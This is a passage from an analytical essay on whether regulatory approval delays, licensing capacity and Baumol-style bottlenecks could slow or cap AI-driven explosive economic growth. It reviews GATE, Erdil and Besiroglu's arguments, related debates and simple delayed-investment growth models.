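Benzell also found that the website doesn't let users model a pessimistic scenario. By default, full automation takes a training run of about 10^36 operations. He entered the maximum, 10^41, and still got growth of 10% a year in 2030. He would like the model to include a regulatory control that changes how much automation the economy gets from a given amount of computing power, which could represent occupational licensing or safety checks. This would improve the model, but it would make regulation another obstacle that spending can overcome. If the rules meant that every task needed ten times as much computing power, the delay would last only until that much had been built, which would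 happen sooner the faster the economy grew.

Potlogea and Ho respond to the general complaint without naming these critics. They accept that GATE has no explicit model of diffusion or robots. They add that some AI researchers find it far too cautious, because it doesn't allow AI software to improve itself very rapidly without a boom in the wider economy. They also worry that adding more and more bottlenecks could mean "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome".

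This warning is fair for bottlenecks that someone adds or adjusts because the growth rate looks too high. That includes GATE's own three add-ons, which the team wrote to make the results less extreme. The warning is a weaker reason for leaving out regulatory approval, because licensing authorities publish their decisions and an economist could use them to measure the length of a typical review before running any simulation. The *GATE* paper already treats chip factories in much this way, except that it converts the measured time into a price.

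Epoch AI has described GATE as a first version from the start, and it promised a technical follow-up in its launch post. In the online documentation, the model still holds productivity constant, and Epoch AI leaves a more realistic treatment to "future versions". The website guide lists the same three add-ons, for research benefits, investor uncertainty and workers who can't change jobs, but none for regulation.

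## How do reviews of the explosive-growth argument judge regulation?

Erdil and Besiroglu considered regulation at length before they helped build GATE, which leaves it out. Their review of the case for explosive growth, first published in 2023 and revised in 2024, works through nine objections, starting with regulation. They weigh the reasons on each side and give a rough probability that regulation will prevent explosive growth, without putting regulation into an equation.

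### Why they expect limits on AI to fail

Erdil and Besiroglu first concede that AI is easier to regulate than it looked ten years earlier. Recent progress has come largely from training bigger models on more data, which takes enormous amounts of computing power, and a large data centre is hard to hide. They think governments could enforce limits on training runs above roughly 10^27 operations for some time. A large, visible failure of an AI system might also frighten people into demanding restrictions.

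Even so, they don't expect the limits to last, mainly because the gains would be so large. AI that could replace most human labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude, so a government that banned it would forgo far more than any government has by restricting an earlier technology. Better AI may also bring overwhelming military advantage. A state that held back would have to trust its rivals to do the same, and the reviewers expect any agreement between governments to be imperfect.

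Enforcement should also get harder over time. The two estimates they cite, both from image recognition, imply that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every 9 to 16 months. If that continued for ten years, the same performance would take about 180 to 10,000 times less computing power, and each unit of computing power would also be cheaper. Many more companies could then break a rule that only a few can break today. AI could in principle become as efficient as the human brain, which reaches human-level performance with very little energy and data. Policing systems that efficient would be as hard as keeping track of every child born.

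For these reasons they expect the control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control exists, but it has not stopped more countries from getting the bomb. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), a podcast interview, Besiroglu explains why he finds nuclear power a weak precedent. Energy receives only about 5% of what the economy pays for its inputs, while labour receives 65% to 70%. When the price of energy halves, the amount people use less than doubles, so improvements in the energy sector shrink its share of the economy. Societies could therefore restrict nuclear power and lose far less than they would by restricting AI.

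Their main historical example is from the Industrial Revolution, when Britain tried to keep its lead by banning the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally, until Parliament gave up and repealed the bans. In the interview, Besiroglu adds that six government departments took part in enforcing the bans. The lists of banned exports covered textile machines but missed the tools used to make them, and the government could not monitor every craftsman who left.

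Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may well delay AI's effects on growth. They see no compelling reason to be confident that it would keep growth at its historical rate for several decades.

### What "unlikely" means

The review judges regulation of AI "unlikely" to block explosive growth, and an appendix defines "unlikely" as a probability of 10% to 33%. Four of the other eight objections get the same rating, and the remaining four get "very unlikely", or 1% to 10%. In a summary of the review, Epoch AI lists regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth, along with very slow automation and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what their users intend.

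If these nine obstacles were independent, the ratings would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at "about as likely as not", or 33% to 66%, given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the tasks in the economy. Their range is higher because they think the obstacles are correlated. For example, if AI turns out to be extremely capable, people will find it easier to get round several obstacles at once, and governments will find it harder to refuse it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider anything below 20% unreasonably low.

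The 10% to 33% estimate covers only whether regulation will block explosive growth this century. Regulation that held growth down until 2060, but no longer, would not count as blocking it. The estimate is therefore little help to someone who wants to know whether growth will take off within ten years of AGI.

The review also leaves the history less settled than the British example suggests. The argument from large gains depends on two questions that the review leaves open: whether societies have often spent many decades blocking innovations worth a tenfold rise in output, and whether delays vary systematically with the value of what they hold up.

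### Do the same arguments apply to reactors, aircraft and drugs?

All of this concerns rules on training and using AI. Erdil and Besiroglu don't separately consider a regulator that accepts AI but wants six years to review a reactor designed by AI, and some of their premises apply to that case better than others.

The argument from falling training costs doesn't apply to reactors and airliners, which stay hard to hide however cheap AI becomes. Drugs are easier to hide, but a company can't sell an unapproved drug openly through hospitals and pharmacies, where most of the money is.

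Rivalry between states gives governments a reason to speed up only some approvals. A government that fears falling behind in AI has a reason to license power stations for data centres quickly, and perhaps military aircraft, but little reason to hurry a new heart drug. Regulation is also easier to sustain than a worldwide restraint on AI, because a national licensing authority can hold up a reactor on its own territory without the agreement between governments that is the weak point highlighted by the arms-control comparison.

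The size of the gains affects both kinds of rule, but in different ways. Allowing AI to replace labour takes one or a few decisions with huge gains, whereas approval involves thousands of decisions, most with ordinary benefits. An official reviewing one reactor design sees the benefit of one reactor and the risk of one accident. Only reforming the whole approval system would bring huge gains, so the pressure would fall more on legislatures than on the officials who review applications.

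The regulation of nuclear power is the obvious precedent for how long AI-designed reactors will wait for a licence. Erdil and Besiroglu say AI won't resemble that case, so the nuclear comparison works against them here. They could reply, building on Besiroglu's point about energy's 5% share, that if electricity were holding back the reinvestment loop, energy would take a larger share of spending and slow licensing would cost much more than it does now.

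The British bans have even less to do with approval. They were meant to keep machines out of foreign hands and did not restrict their use in Britain. A foreign manufacturer who obtained a smuggled spinning machine could start spinning, whereas a company with a smuggled reactor design would still need a licence. The episode does support the idea that a technology blocked in one country will appear in another.

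### Would one permissive country be enough?

That idea matters because explosive growth is defined by world output, so it doesn't require every country to grow quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that regulation could prevent it only through lasting coordination across most of the world.

Davidson had made the point more directly in 2021, in an exchange about his report on explosive growth with the economist Ben Jones, one of its reviewers. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Jones's comments and a review by Ben Garfinkel as sources of the objection that regulation could curtail growth. Jones thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely, partly for political reasons. It would mean replacing most of the economy's equipment every few years. In his example, airlines and pilots would try to block whatever was about to make aeroplanes worthless, and governments already struggle with such demands at ordinary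 growth rates.

Davidson suggested that AI could do most of the work in a regulated profession while a qualified human gave legal approval. Jones replied that the human approval would then be the bottleneck. Davidson accepted that politics could delay explosive growth significantly, but not that it could prevent it for good. He argued that if a single region let AI and robots automate its economy, its output would grow explosively, and other regions would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy.

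The arithmetic supports him, if the region can sustain its growth. If one country grows by 50% a year and everyone else by 3%, world growth reaches 30% once that country produces about 57% of world output. A country that starts with a quarter of the world economy reaches that share in about four years, and one that starts with 1% needs about 13. If the country grew at exactly 30% a year, world growth would never quite reach 30%, because the slower countries would always pull the average down a little.

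A country with permissive regulation would find explosive growth harder to sustain than to start. It can license its own reactors and factories, but it can't approve its aircraft or medicines for sale elsewhere, and if it imports its chips, it has to wait for other countries to permit new chip factories. So the argument works best for a large economy with most of the supply chain at home.

It is also doubtful that other countries would copy the first country. Jones noted that most people live in countries that have failed to adopt existing technologies, and that consumption there is 5 to 20 times lower than in the richest economies, or even 100 times lower. Bad governance has kept these countries from making large gains that have been possible for decades. Davidson replied that a shortage of skills explains part of this gap, and that AI could supply them. His argument could still hold without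 imitation, though, because the first country could outgrow the rest.

### Clancy's billion little bottlenecks

Jones was thinking mostly about people who stand to lose from change. Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, worried more about ordinary rules that nobody wrote with AI in mind. In *The Great Inflection*, a June 2023 debate in *Asterisk* magazine, he and Besiroglu disagreed about whether such rules would slow growth much. Their test was growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, which is stricter than 30% in a single year. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

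Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including approval rules that the growth models omit. Builders need planning permission and often an environmental assessment. Drug companies must run clinical trials before the Food and Drug Administration will consider their products, and flying autonomous vehicles requires clearance from the Federal Aviation Administration. Doctors, engineers and plumbers need licences. Clancy expects governments to rewrite these rules eventually for a world with AGI, but through democratic lawmaking, which is slow. He sets aside rules on AI itself as "a whole can of worms".

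Besiroglu first replies that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year, so hobbyists will be able to afford in ten years what only the largest companies can afford now. At that rate, a $100 million training run would come down to about $10,000. This is a good answer to limits on training, but it doesn't address other delays, such as the wait for planning permission in Clancy's example of a builder. Besiroglu grants that rules will keep AI out of some services, such as law and medicine, and that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy and genetic engineering. He again argues that the gains from AI would be large enough to make people remove the rules or get round them. He also suggests, with regret, that AI could weaken democracy. If human labour lost most of its value and machines could suppress protests, the owners of AI might end up shaping the rules.

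His more specific answer on waiting times is that, with perhaps a thousand times more thought going into research, companies could run many tests at the same time and replace some of them with simulations. This is plausible for rockets. For drugs, it would probably make some trials unnecessary, but a trial that follows patients for three years still takes three years, even if others run alongside it, and a simulation shortens approval only if the regulator accepts it as evidence.

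Clancy finally objects that much of this argument assumes its conclusion. The claim that governments will give way depends on AI being immensely valuable. If other bottlenecks make AI less valuable than Besiroglu expects, governments will also be under less pressure to change the rules. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly note in their review that AI with a smaller economic impact would be easier to regulate.

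Approval rules make the problem worse. If slow permits keep the early gains small, voters and legislators may never see the gains that are supposed to persuade them to relax the rules. How likely this is depends on how much AI can achieve without new permits. If software and existing buildings are enough for a large rise in output, people will see the gains well before regulators license the reactors. Davidson and Jones disagreed about the size of that rise. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, Jones expected income per person to rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple.

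Clancy's 10% to 20% chance of explosive growth is in the range that Erdil and Besiroglu call unreasonably low, but they differ partly because Clancy had to bet on such growth lasting a whole decade. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu called any estimate from 25% to 75% reasonable.

### Hammond on what breaking through would take

If the incentives are as strong as Besiroglu thinks, growth might "break through" regulation. Samuel Hammond, in his 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this would mean massive violations of property rights and a change of regime, because today's institutions can't handle so much economic activity so quickly. He isn't persuaded by the precedent Erdil and Besiroglu cite, China's growth of 10% a year and occasionally 15%, because China started from a much lower base. A person can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four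 seconds, he writes, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be deadly.

Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. He thinks technology and institutions explain most of the difference between rich and poor countries, and cites as evidence that migrants from poor countries close 40% or more of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive. If institutions matter that much, adding digital workers to an economy with the same courts, planning boards and licensing authorities may raise growth less than the models predict.

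Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to institutional theories of growth. In the Hear This Idea interview, a year after Hammond's essay, Besiroglu agreed that institutions matter a lot but said that these theories explain the long acceleration of growth much less well than theories based on population and ideas. That may be right about the past 10,000 years, but we can't use it to estimate how many building permits a planning board can issue.

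Hammond and Besiroglu disagree less about the political consequences than they seem to. Besiroglu describes AI owners writing the rules while machines put down protests, which most people would call a change of regime. Hammond treats such an outcome as a reason to doubt the forecast, whereas Besiroglu treats it as one way the forecast could come true.

Hammond's claim is too strong, because a legislature can give a licensing authority more staff or a shorter deadline without violating anyone's property rights. But he is right that those who expect growth to overcome regulation should explain how that would happen. Saying that "the incentives are enormous" explains why someone would want to change the rules, but not who would change them or how long that would take.

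### Later statements by Erdil and Besiroglu

Besiroglu sounded a little more confident in September 2024, when he told Hear This Idea that the chance of explosive growth was about three-quarters, given AI that can replace most workers. This isn't strictly comparable with his earlier 65%, because the debate with Clancy required explosive growth to last a full decade. He expected regulation to delay explosive growth by perhaps "multiple years". If regulation did stop AI altogether, he thought it would most likely be through an early ban on large training runs, before anyone had shown convincingly what AI could do for the economy, but he considered even that less likely than not.

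By April 2025 he and Erdil had founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work and so has a commercial interest in the question. The Dwarkesh Podcast introduced them that month as doubting that an intelligence explosion is plausible and not expecting AGI until 2045 or later, but still convinced that explosive growth is coming. That timeline would give legislatures about twenty years to reform their approval rules. Their forecast is for the whole century, so it would still be correct if AGI arrived in 2045 and slow approvals then delayed explosive growth until 2065.

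## What happens when a delay or a capacity limit is added?

Slow approvals could postpone explosive growth without slowing it if the delayed product is outside the reinvestment loop, as a new heart drug is. If the product is part of the loop, such as a power station for data centres, the delay could also make growth slower for as long as the rules last.

None of the AI growth models discussed so far includes an approval delay, but adding one to the simplest model gives a rough idea of the delay's effect. The results are calculated for a very simple economy and are not forecasts.

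### Investment that takes effect gradually

Erdil and Besiroglu add a delay to investment in Appendix E of their review. In their simplified economy, output is proportional to capital (Y = A·K), where capital includes digital workers, and people save a fixed share s of output. Without delay, capital grows at the rate g = s·A. If each dollar of capital produces $1.50 of output a year and people save 20% of that output, g is 30% a year.

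In the appendix, savings take time to become new capital. The investment that takes effect, I, is a moving average of past savings in which recent savings count most:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η · (sY − I)

The average delay is 1/η years. Growth settles at:

λ = η · (−1 + √(1 + 4g/η)) / 2

Here λ is the growth rate of the economy, not the research exponent of the earlier equations. If η equals g, growth falls to about 62% of what it would have been. These rates assume that growth compounds continuously instead of once a year, so the threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, is a rate of 0.262, and a rate of 0.3 is 35% a year.

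Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored", because A and s are even more uncertain. That is reasonable for judging whether growth would be several times faster than today, but less so near the 30% threshold. With g at 0.3 and an average delay of three years and four months, growth falls from 35% a year to 20%, which is no longer explosive.

They also suggest that the delay matters only if 1/η is much longer than 18 months, which is 1/A at their value of 2/3 per year. But they may have inverted A, because the formula in their previous appendix gives about 1.5 per year at their estimate of $15,000 for each AI worker. With A at 1.5, the benchmark would be eight months. They expect the real delay to be a few years, which is longer than either figure.

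Using Appendix E for approval is an adaptation, in which savings wait for a licence instead of for construction.

### A fixed delay in every cycle

A moving average is an odd description of a licensing authority. If the average delay is five years, 18% of investment takes effect within the first year, as if some reactors got their licences almost at once. The opposite assumption is that every investment waits exactly L years. Capital then grows by what people saved L years ago:

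dK/dt = g · K(t − L)

If the economy grows steadily at rate λ, its capital L years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−λL). Putting that into the equation and dividing by K gives:

λ = g · e^(−λL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because faster growth partly limits itself. Investment taking effect now was paid for with earlier savings, and the faster the economy has grown since then, the smaller those savings are relative to its current size.

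Economists have long studied equations like this one, usually to represent construction time. The idea that capital takes time to build goes back to Jevons in 1871, according to *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling*, a 2025 survey. The survey reports that some models use a single fixed lag, while others let investment depend more smoothly on the past. In *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, Bambi (2008) added construction time to an economy where output is proportional to capital. He proved that this economy has exactly one path of steady growth and approaches it in waves. So the growth rates in the table are long-run rates, and an economy could swing above and below them before settling.

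| Growth rate without delay (g) | Delay in years (L or 1/η) | Growth rate with a fixed delay | Growth rate with a moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (35% a year) | 1 | 0.237 (27%) | 0.242 (27%) |
| 0.3 (35% a year) | 5 | 0.145 (16%) | 0.165 (18%) |
| 0.3 (35% a year) | 10 | 0.105 (11%) | 0.130 (14%) |
| 1.0 (172% a year) | 1 | 0.567 (76%) | 0.618 (86%) |
| 1.0 (172% a year) | 5 | 0.265 (30%) | 0.358 (43%) |
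| 1.0 (172% a year) | 10 | 0.175 (19%) | 0.270 (31%) |

An economy that would grow at a rate of 0.3 without delay stops being explosive once the fixed delay exceeds about six months. At a rate of 1.0, the threshold is about five years. If the robot economy could double every year, as Forethought's interview suggested, a six-year licensing delay for everything in the loop would cut its growth from 100% a year to about 23%.

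Even 11% a year would be more than three times the normal rate. A fixed delay can therefore prevent explosive growth as defined here and still allow the world economy to grow faster than it ever has.

The two kinds of delay have different effects because investment that takes effect early compounds. Under the moving average, some investment takes effect quickly, and its output funds further investment while the rest is still delayed. This gain is larger than the loss from investment that takes effect late.

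The difference between a moving average and a fixed delay matters more the faster the loop would otherwise run. If better AI raises g tenfold, from 0.3 to 3.0, while the delay stays at ten years, growth rises from 14% to 65% a year under the moving average, but only from 11% to 28% under the fixed delay. Anyone who expects very fast technological progress therefore needs to know whether a few projects can get through early, as well as how long the average project waits.

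Real approval probably falls between the two. An application may pass through several stages of varying length, such as a design review, an environmental assessment and a site permit. *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE* (2020) uses a method called the linear chain trick to turn spread-out delays into ordinary differential equations, and this method can also represent a series of stages. If g is 1.0 and approval has three stages that take five years in total on average, growth is about 35% a year, compared with 43% for one stage and 30% for a fixed delay. Adding more stages without changing the average total moves growth closer to the fixed-delay result, because an application becomes unlikely to get through all of them quickly.

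### When the money is spent

Both equations assume that investors spend all the money before the delay begins. That fits a finished factory that needs permission to open, but not a building permit, which a company gets before construction starts.

The timing of payments affects growth even in models of ordinary construction. Fernández and Ruiz show in *Time-to build, growth and welfare* that when output is proportional to capital, steady growth depends on how a project's costs are spread over its construction period. Money a company hasn't yet spent on one project can go into another.

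In the extreme case, applying costs almost nothing and construction is immediate once the permit arrives. Companies that expected the boom could apply years ahead and keep a stock of approved sites. After the first L years, the economy would grow at its full rate g, so the wait for approval would postpone explosive growth without slowing it.

Companies can apply early for permits for data centres or standard power stations, which is a serious weakness in the table as a guide to those permits. But applying early requires a lot of foresight. In an economy growing by 30% a year with a ten-year delay, companies would have to apply today for about 14 times as many projects as they are building now, and the authority would have to accept many speculative applications. Nobody can apply early for approval of a reactor that AI hasn't designed yet, so new designs would still have to wait.

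### Approval outside the loop

Now suppose that chips, robots and power stations need no approval, but every product sold to consumers waits ten years. The loop runs at full speed. Once the first products are approved, consumer output also grows at full speed, but it stays ten years behind where it would otherwise have been. If the economy grows by 30% a year, consumer output is then about one-fourteenth of what it would have been without the delay. At normal growth of 3%, the same delay would lower it by only about a quarter.

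GWP would fall by less, because it also includes the machines and power stations that weren't delayed. But a lower level of output is still a loss for someone who needs a new medicine, even though the growth rate is the same.

In many economies, only some investment would be delayed. If half of the investment in the loop waited ten years and the other half took effect immediately, growth would fall from 35% to about 19% a year when g is 0.3, compared with 11% if everything waited. When g is 1.0, growth would still be about 65% a year. The exempt half sets a floor on growth because exempt capital can keep producing more exempt capital. This assumes that exempt capital can replace delayed capital, so that an economy short of licensed power stations can build more of something else. The floor would be much lower if every data centre needed one of those power stations.

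### Two growth models with an approval delay

A few economists have included regulatory approval in growth models, though not to study AI. Two of these models have opposite implications for long-run growth.

*Examination and Approval of New Products in an Endogenous Growth Model* (Akimoto and Morimoto, 2017) starts from a model in which companies spend part of output on inventing new products, and having more products raises output. It adds an authority that must approve each product before anyone can make it. Every application has the same chance, µ, of approval at each moment, so the average delay is 1/µ. Akimoto and Morimoto knew of no earlier macroeconomic study of examination times based on this kind of model.

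In their model, a longer delay permanently lowers growth. A company earns nothing while it waits for approval, so inventing is less profitable and companies invest less in research. If the delay is long enough, steady growth stops. Their formula for the return on research has the same form as the growth formula in Appendix E, with µ in place of η and the return without delay in place of g. The match is partly a mathematical coincidence, but it also arises because a constant chance of approval produces the same spread of delays as the moving average.

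Akimoto and Morimoto's example uses numbers based partly on American patent examination. In it, growth is 2% a year with an average delay of about two years and four months. Putting other delays into their equations gives growth of about 2.5% with immediate approval and 1.6% with a six-year delay. These effects are modest because growth in the example is slow. Akimoto and Morimoto call the model highly stylised and don't present its numbers as estimates. Because the model also includes the cost of faster examination, the best delay for households in the example is about nine months rather than zero.

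*Patent term extensions and commercialization lags in the pharmaceutical industry* (Hu, Lu and Lai, 2022) models a fixed delay between the invention of a drug and its sale. The delay is 13.5 years and covers clinical trials as well as review by the US Food and Drug Administration, so only part of it is regulatory. Drug technology improves at a rate that depends on population growth and on how hard new ideas are to find. The delay doesn't appear in the formula for that rate, but it does affect consumption and welfare.

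The two models disagree because they make the growth of research depend on different things. In Akimoto and Morimoto's model, research uses output, so a delay in turning inventions into output reduces later research. In Hu and colleagues' semi-endogenous model, the long-run growth of research depends on population growth, and a drug delay doesn't change how many people are born. Digital workers would make research depend on output again, so an economy with AI would be closer to the first model, at least for approvals of inventions that raise the output available for research.

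In the first model, investors may also respond to longer delays by investing less, which would reduce growth further. The table leaves out this effect, and Appendix E and the fixed-delay equation assume that people save the same share of output whatever the return.

### Delay when growth accelerates

So far, doubling capital has doubled output, which produces steady growth. In the semi-endogenous models with digital workers, doubling all inputs more than doubles output, so growth accelerates until, in the equations, output becomes infinite on a definite date.

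In the simplest case in their Appendix B, Erdil and Besiroglu show that output then follows:

dY/dt ∝ Y^(2 − 1/d)

Doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2^d. If d is 4/3, close to the 1.32 in the earlier semi-endogenous example, the exponent is 1.25. With that exponent and an initial continuous growth rate of 0.3 per year, output becomes infinite after about 13 years.

A fixed delay prevents output from becoming infinite in a finite time. If all reinvestment is delayed by five years, whatever takes effect in the next five years comes from output the economy has already produced, which is finite. Output therefore stays finite over those five years, and the same reasoning applies to each five-year period after that.

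But growth still accelerates, because if the economy grew at a constant rate, the investment taking effect would grow 1.25 times as fast as the economy and push the growth rate up. A simple calculation uses the same starting numbers, a five-year delay and constant output before the start. In it, output grows only about tenfold by the date when it would have become infinite without the delay. Growth is below 20% a year at that date, doesn't pass 30% until nearly 30 years after the start, and keeps rising after that.

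A delay of this kind could therefore postpone explosive growth by decades without preventing it. The calculation is sensitive to its starting point, and real economies would reach physical limits long before growth in either version became extreme. The calculation mainly shows that a fixed delay affects how fast growth accelerates more than whether it accelerates.

The moving average is a much weaker constraint here too. A little new investment always takes effect immediately, so if output more than doubles when capital doubles, the equations of Appendix E still reach infinity in finite time, though later. The same can happen under a fixed delay if some kinds of reinvestment are exempt. For example, delays on factories would not prevent it if software research alone could raise output more than proportionally without waiting for a permit.

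### A fixed number of approvals a year

With a delay, each approval comes late, but the number of approvals can still grow with the economy. Akimoto and Morimoto also assume such growth: in their model, the authority approves a constant fraction of its backlog, so twice as many applications produce twice as many approvals, and taxes on wages pay for the extra work.

An authority that can approve only a fixed number of projects a year has a different effect. Suppose an economy's output is proportional to its number of power stations, all the same size. If it starts with 100 and the authority licenses 30 new ones a year, the economy grows by 30% in the first year. After ten years it has 400 power stations, and 30 more is an increase of only 7.5%. After 30 years it has 1,000, and growth is 3%. Output keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero however good the AI is and however much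 investors are willing to spend.

The result depends on each approval adding the same amount. Companies would try to get round the limit by applying for larger power stations, and if the average approved project grew by 10% a year, output would also grow at that rate in the long run. A new technology that raises productivity everywhere by 1% also adds more output as the economy grows, so thirty such approvals a year would allow steady annual growth of about 35%.

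A regulator might also limit expansion on purpose. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a cap on how much a company may scale up a technology in each period. In their model, the company may gain from a dangerous technology without bearing all the harm, and scaling up is irreversible. The company and the regulator learn about the dangers partly as the technology is used and partly as time passes. They prove that a cap that changes as the regulator learns gives society the best worst-case outcome. Of the policies that achieve this outcome, it is the only one that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

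Koh and Sanguanmoo's model doesn't calculate economic growth, but its policy shows how a speed limit differs from a delay, since the company can start immediately as long as each step is small enough. If the cap allowed the same absolute increase every year, the technology's growth rate would fall toward zero, as it does with the power stations. A cap that allowed a fixed percentage increase would hold growth at that percentage. The cap in the model loosens or tightens with new evidence, so it could produce either result.

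### When approval capacity grows

If the authority licenses 5% more power stations each year, the economy's growth settles at 5%. The growth in the number of approvals then limits the economy's long-run growth, as population growth does in semi-endogenous models. In one such model, in Erdil and Besiroglu's Appendix C, long-run growth is about one and a half times population growth.

Explosive growth would then require approval capacity to rise by about 30% a year, unless projects also became larger. Authorities have expanded quickly before, but not that quickly. According to figures that Akimoto and Morimoto collected, Japan's medicines regulator increased its staff from 256 in 2004 to 753 in 2014, or about 11% a year. The US patent office grew from 3,681 examiners in 2004 to 7,928 in 2013, or about 9% a year. Staff numbers are a rough measure of capacity, because better methods let each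 reviewer decide more cases.

Reviewing may also get harder as products accumulate. Xie's *Regulatory Growth Theory* (2017) builds a growth model around the risk that a new product interacts badly with existing ones. One example is opioids and benzodiazepines, two useful kinds of medicine that can kill when taken together. Xie finds that over about five decades, the number of approved drugs in the United States rose 3.4-fold while the number of known types of drug interaction rose twelvefold, which is roughly the square of 3.4.

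The pattern is unsurprising, since the number of possible pairs also rises with roughly the square of the number of drugs. If reviewers had to check each new product against every existing one, a constant staff would approve products more slowly as the list grew. If reviewing effort rose by a steady percentage each year, the number of approved products would grow at only about half that rate. For approved products to grow by 30% a year, reviewing effort would have to rise by about 69% a year.

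Xie argues that this kind of burden can make GDP grow much more slowly than knowledge, and that it helps explain why the budgets of US federal regulators rose almost twentyfold between 1960 and 2014 while real GDP rose fivefold. Other factors, such as new laws on pollution or workplace safety, could also explain the budget growth. His evidence on interactions comes from drugs, which can interact inside a patient's body, whereas two office blocks or two reactors on separate sites have far fewer ways to interfere with each other.

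AI could do much of the checking if the law allowed it. Approval capacity would then depend on computing power, so investment could expand it along with the rest of the economy. Fixed public comment periods would still impose a delay of L years.

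## Can a slow regulated sector cap the growth of the whole economy?

Slow approvals can hold back growth even when they don't slow the reinvestment loop. Suppose AI makes software and accounting almost free, while planning boards and medical regulators keep the supply of homes and medical treatments growing at its old pace. People would soon have all the software they could use and would spend most of their income on homes and treatments. Living standards would then rise about as fast as the supply of homes and treatments.

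Economists call this the Baumol effect, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. A barber cuts hair about as fast as barbers did a century ago, but his pay has risen because he could otherwise work in an industry where productivity has grown. This has made haircuts more expensive relative to factory goods. In general, activities that improve slowly take a rising share of spending and hold back total growth.

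Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2018, treating AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over one task after another. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, an economy in the 2018 model can automate nearly everything and still grow at a limited rate. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) points out that growth can also explode if AI fully automates both production and research. In slides for a talk, Charles Jones (2025) says growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

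### How the slowest task comes to set the pace

Models of this kind usually combine tasks with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) formula:

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and the weights α add up to 1. If the substitution parameter ρ is below zero, every task is essential. When ρ is −2, a task with a weight of 25% limits total output to twice the amount of that task, however plentiful everything else becomes.

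The growth rate of total output is an average of the growth rates of the tasks, weighted by spending:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …, where sᵢ = αᵢ(Yᵢ/Y)^ρ

Because ρ is negative, a task whose output grows more slowly than total output takes a growing share of spending. Eventually the slowest task takes nearly all spending, and the whole economy grows at that task's rate.

For example, suppose a quarter of the economy grows by 1% a year and the rest by 30%. Total growth starts at about 22%. If ρ is −2, the slow sector accounts for 90% of spending within seven years, and total growth falls below 4% when output has only doubled. If ρ is −0.65, the default in Epoch AI's GATE model, the same slowdown takes about 20 years, and output rises almost ninefold in the meantime.

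Computers have already followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income paid for computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The amount of computing power grew enormously, but it became so cheap that its share of income still fell, as expected when ρ is below zero.

### How far can output rise first?

A low limit on long-run growth can still allow a large level effect. Suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of every task except a share f, which stays with people. The plentiful tasks drop out of the CES formula, because an infinite number raised to a negative power is zero. If the people who did the automated work stay out of the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of:

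f^(1/ρ)

If they can all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/f times as many workers, and output rises by a factor of:

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the version in which workers can move, which produces the hundredfold rise in their earlier example. If workers could not move, output in that example would rise only tenfold.

They admit they have little idea what f should be and see no obvious reason within this argument for it to be below 25%. The table uses 25% and a more optimistic 5%.

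| Share left to people (f) | ρ | Rise in output if workers move | Rise in output if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.65 | 34-fold | 8-fold |
| 25% | −2 | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 25% | −5 | 5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 5% | −0.65 | 2,000-fold | 100-fold |
| 5% | −2 | 89-fold | 4.5-fold |

Whether an eightfold rise counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. It could mean growth of 30% a year for about eight years, or 7% a year for about thirty. A twofold rise would allow 30% growth for less than three years.

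The largest numbers in the table also require unlimited AI. If AI supplied only ten times as much of each automated task, f were 25% and nobody moved, output would rise 3.8-fold at a ρ of −0.65, instead of 8-fold. At −2 it would still almost double, because the remaining tasks are already almost the only limit on output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware then in the world could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, so even a tenfold increase would require many new chips.

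When workers can move, output rises by at least a factor of 1/f, however negative ρ is, so a share of 25% means at least a fourfold rise. When they can't move, the gain shrinks towards zero as ρ falls. This may help explain why Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed in their 2021 exchange about AI that becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Davidson's fourfold rise is what the formula with moving workers gives at a ρ of −1. That formula always gives at least a doubling here, so it can't produce Jones's 50% rise, which is possible if workers can't move.

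### Can more people speed up approval?

The formula with moving workers assumes that displaced accountants can move into the remaining work. This seems reasonable for care homes, but much less so for regulatory approval. Extra staff can't shorten a mandatory three-year trial. Most accountants also can't review a reactor's safety case without years of training, and a licensing authority can hire them only if a legislature or the applicants fund the positions.

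For these reasons, the formula without movement is probably the better guide to approval. But it is too pessimistic if it holds the number of approvals fixed, because more staff can run more trials at once. The formula describes a limit on how much gets approved, not the time each trial takes, which is a delay with the effects worked out in the previous section.

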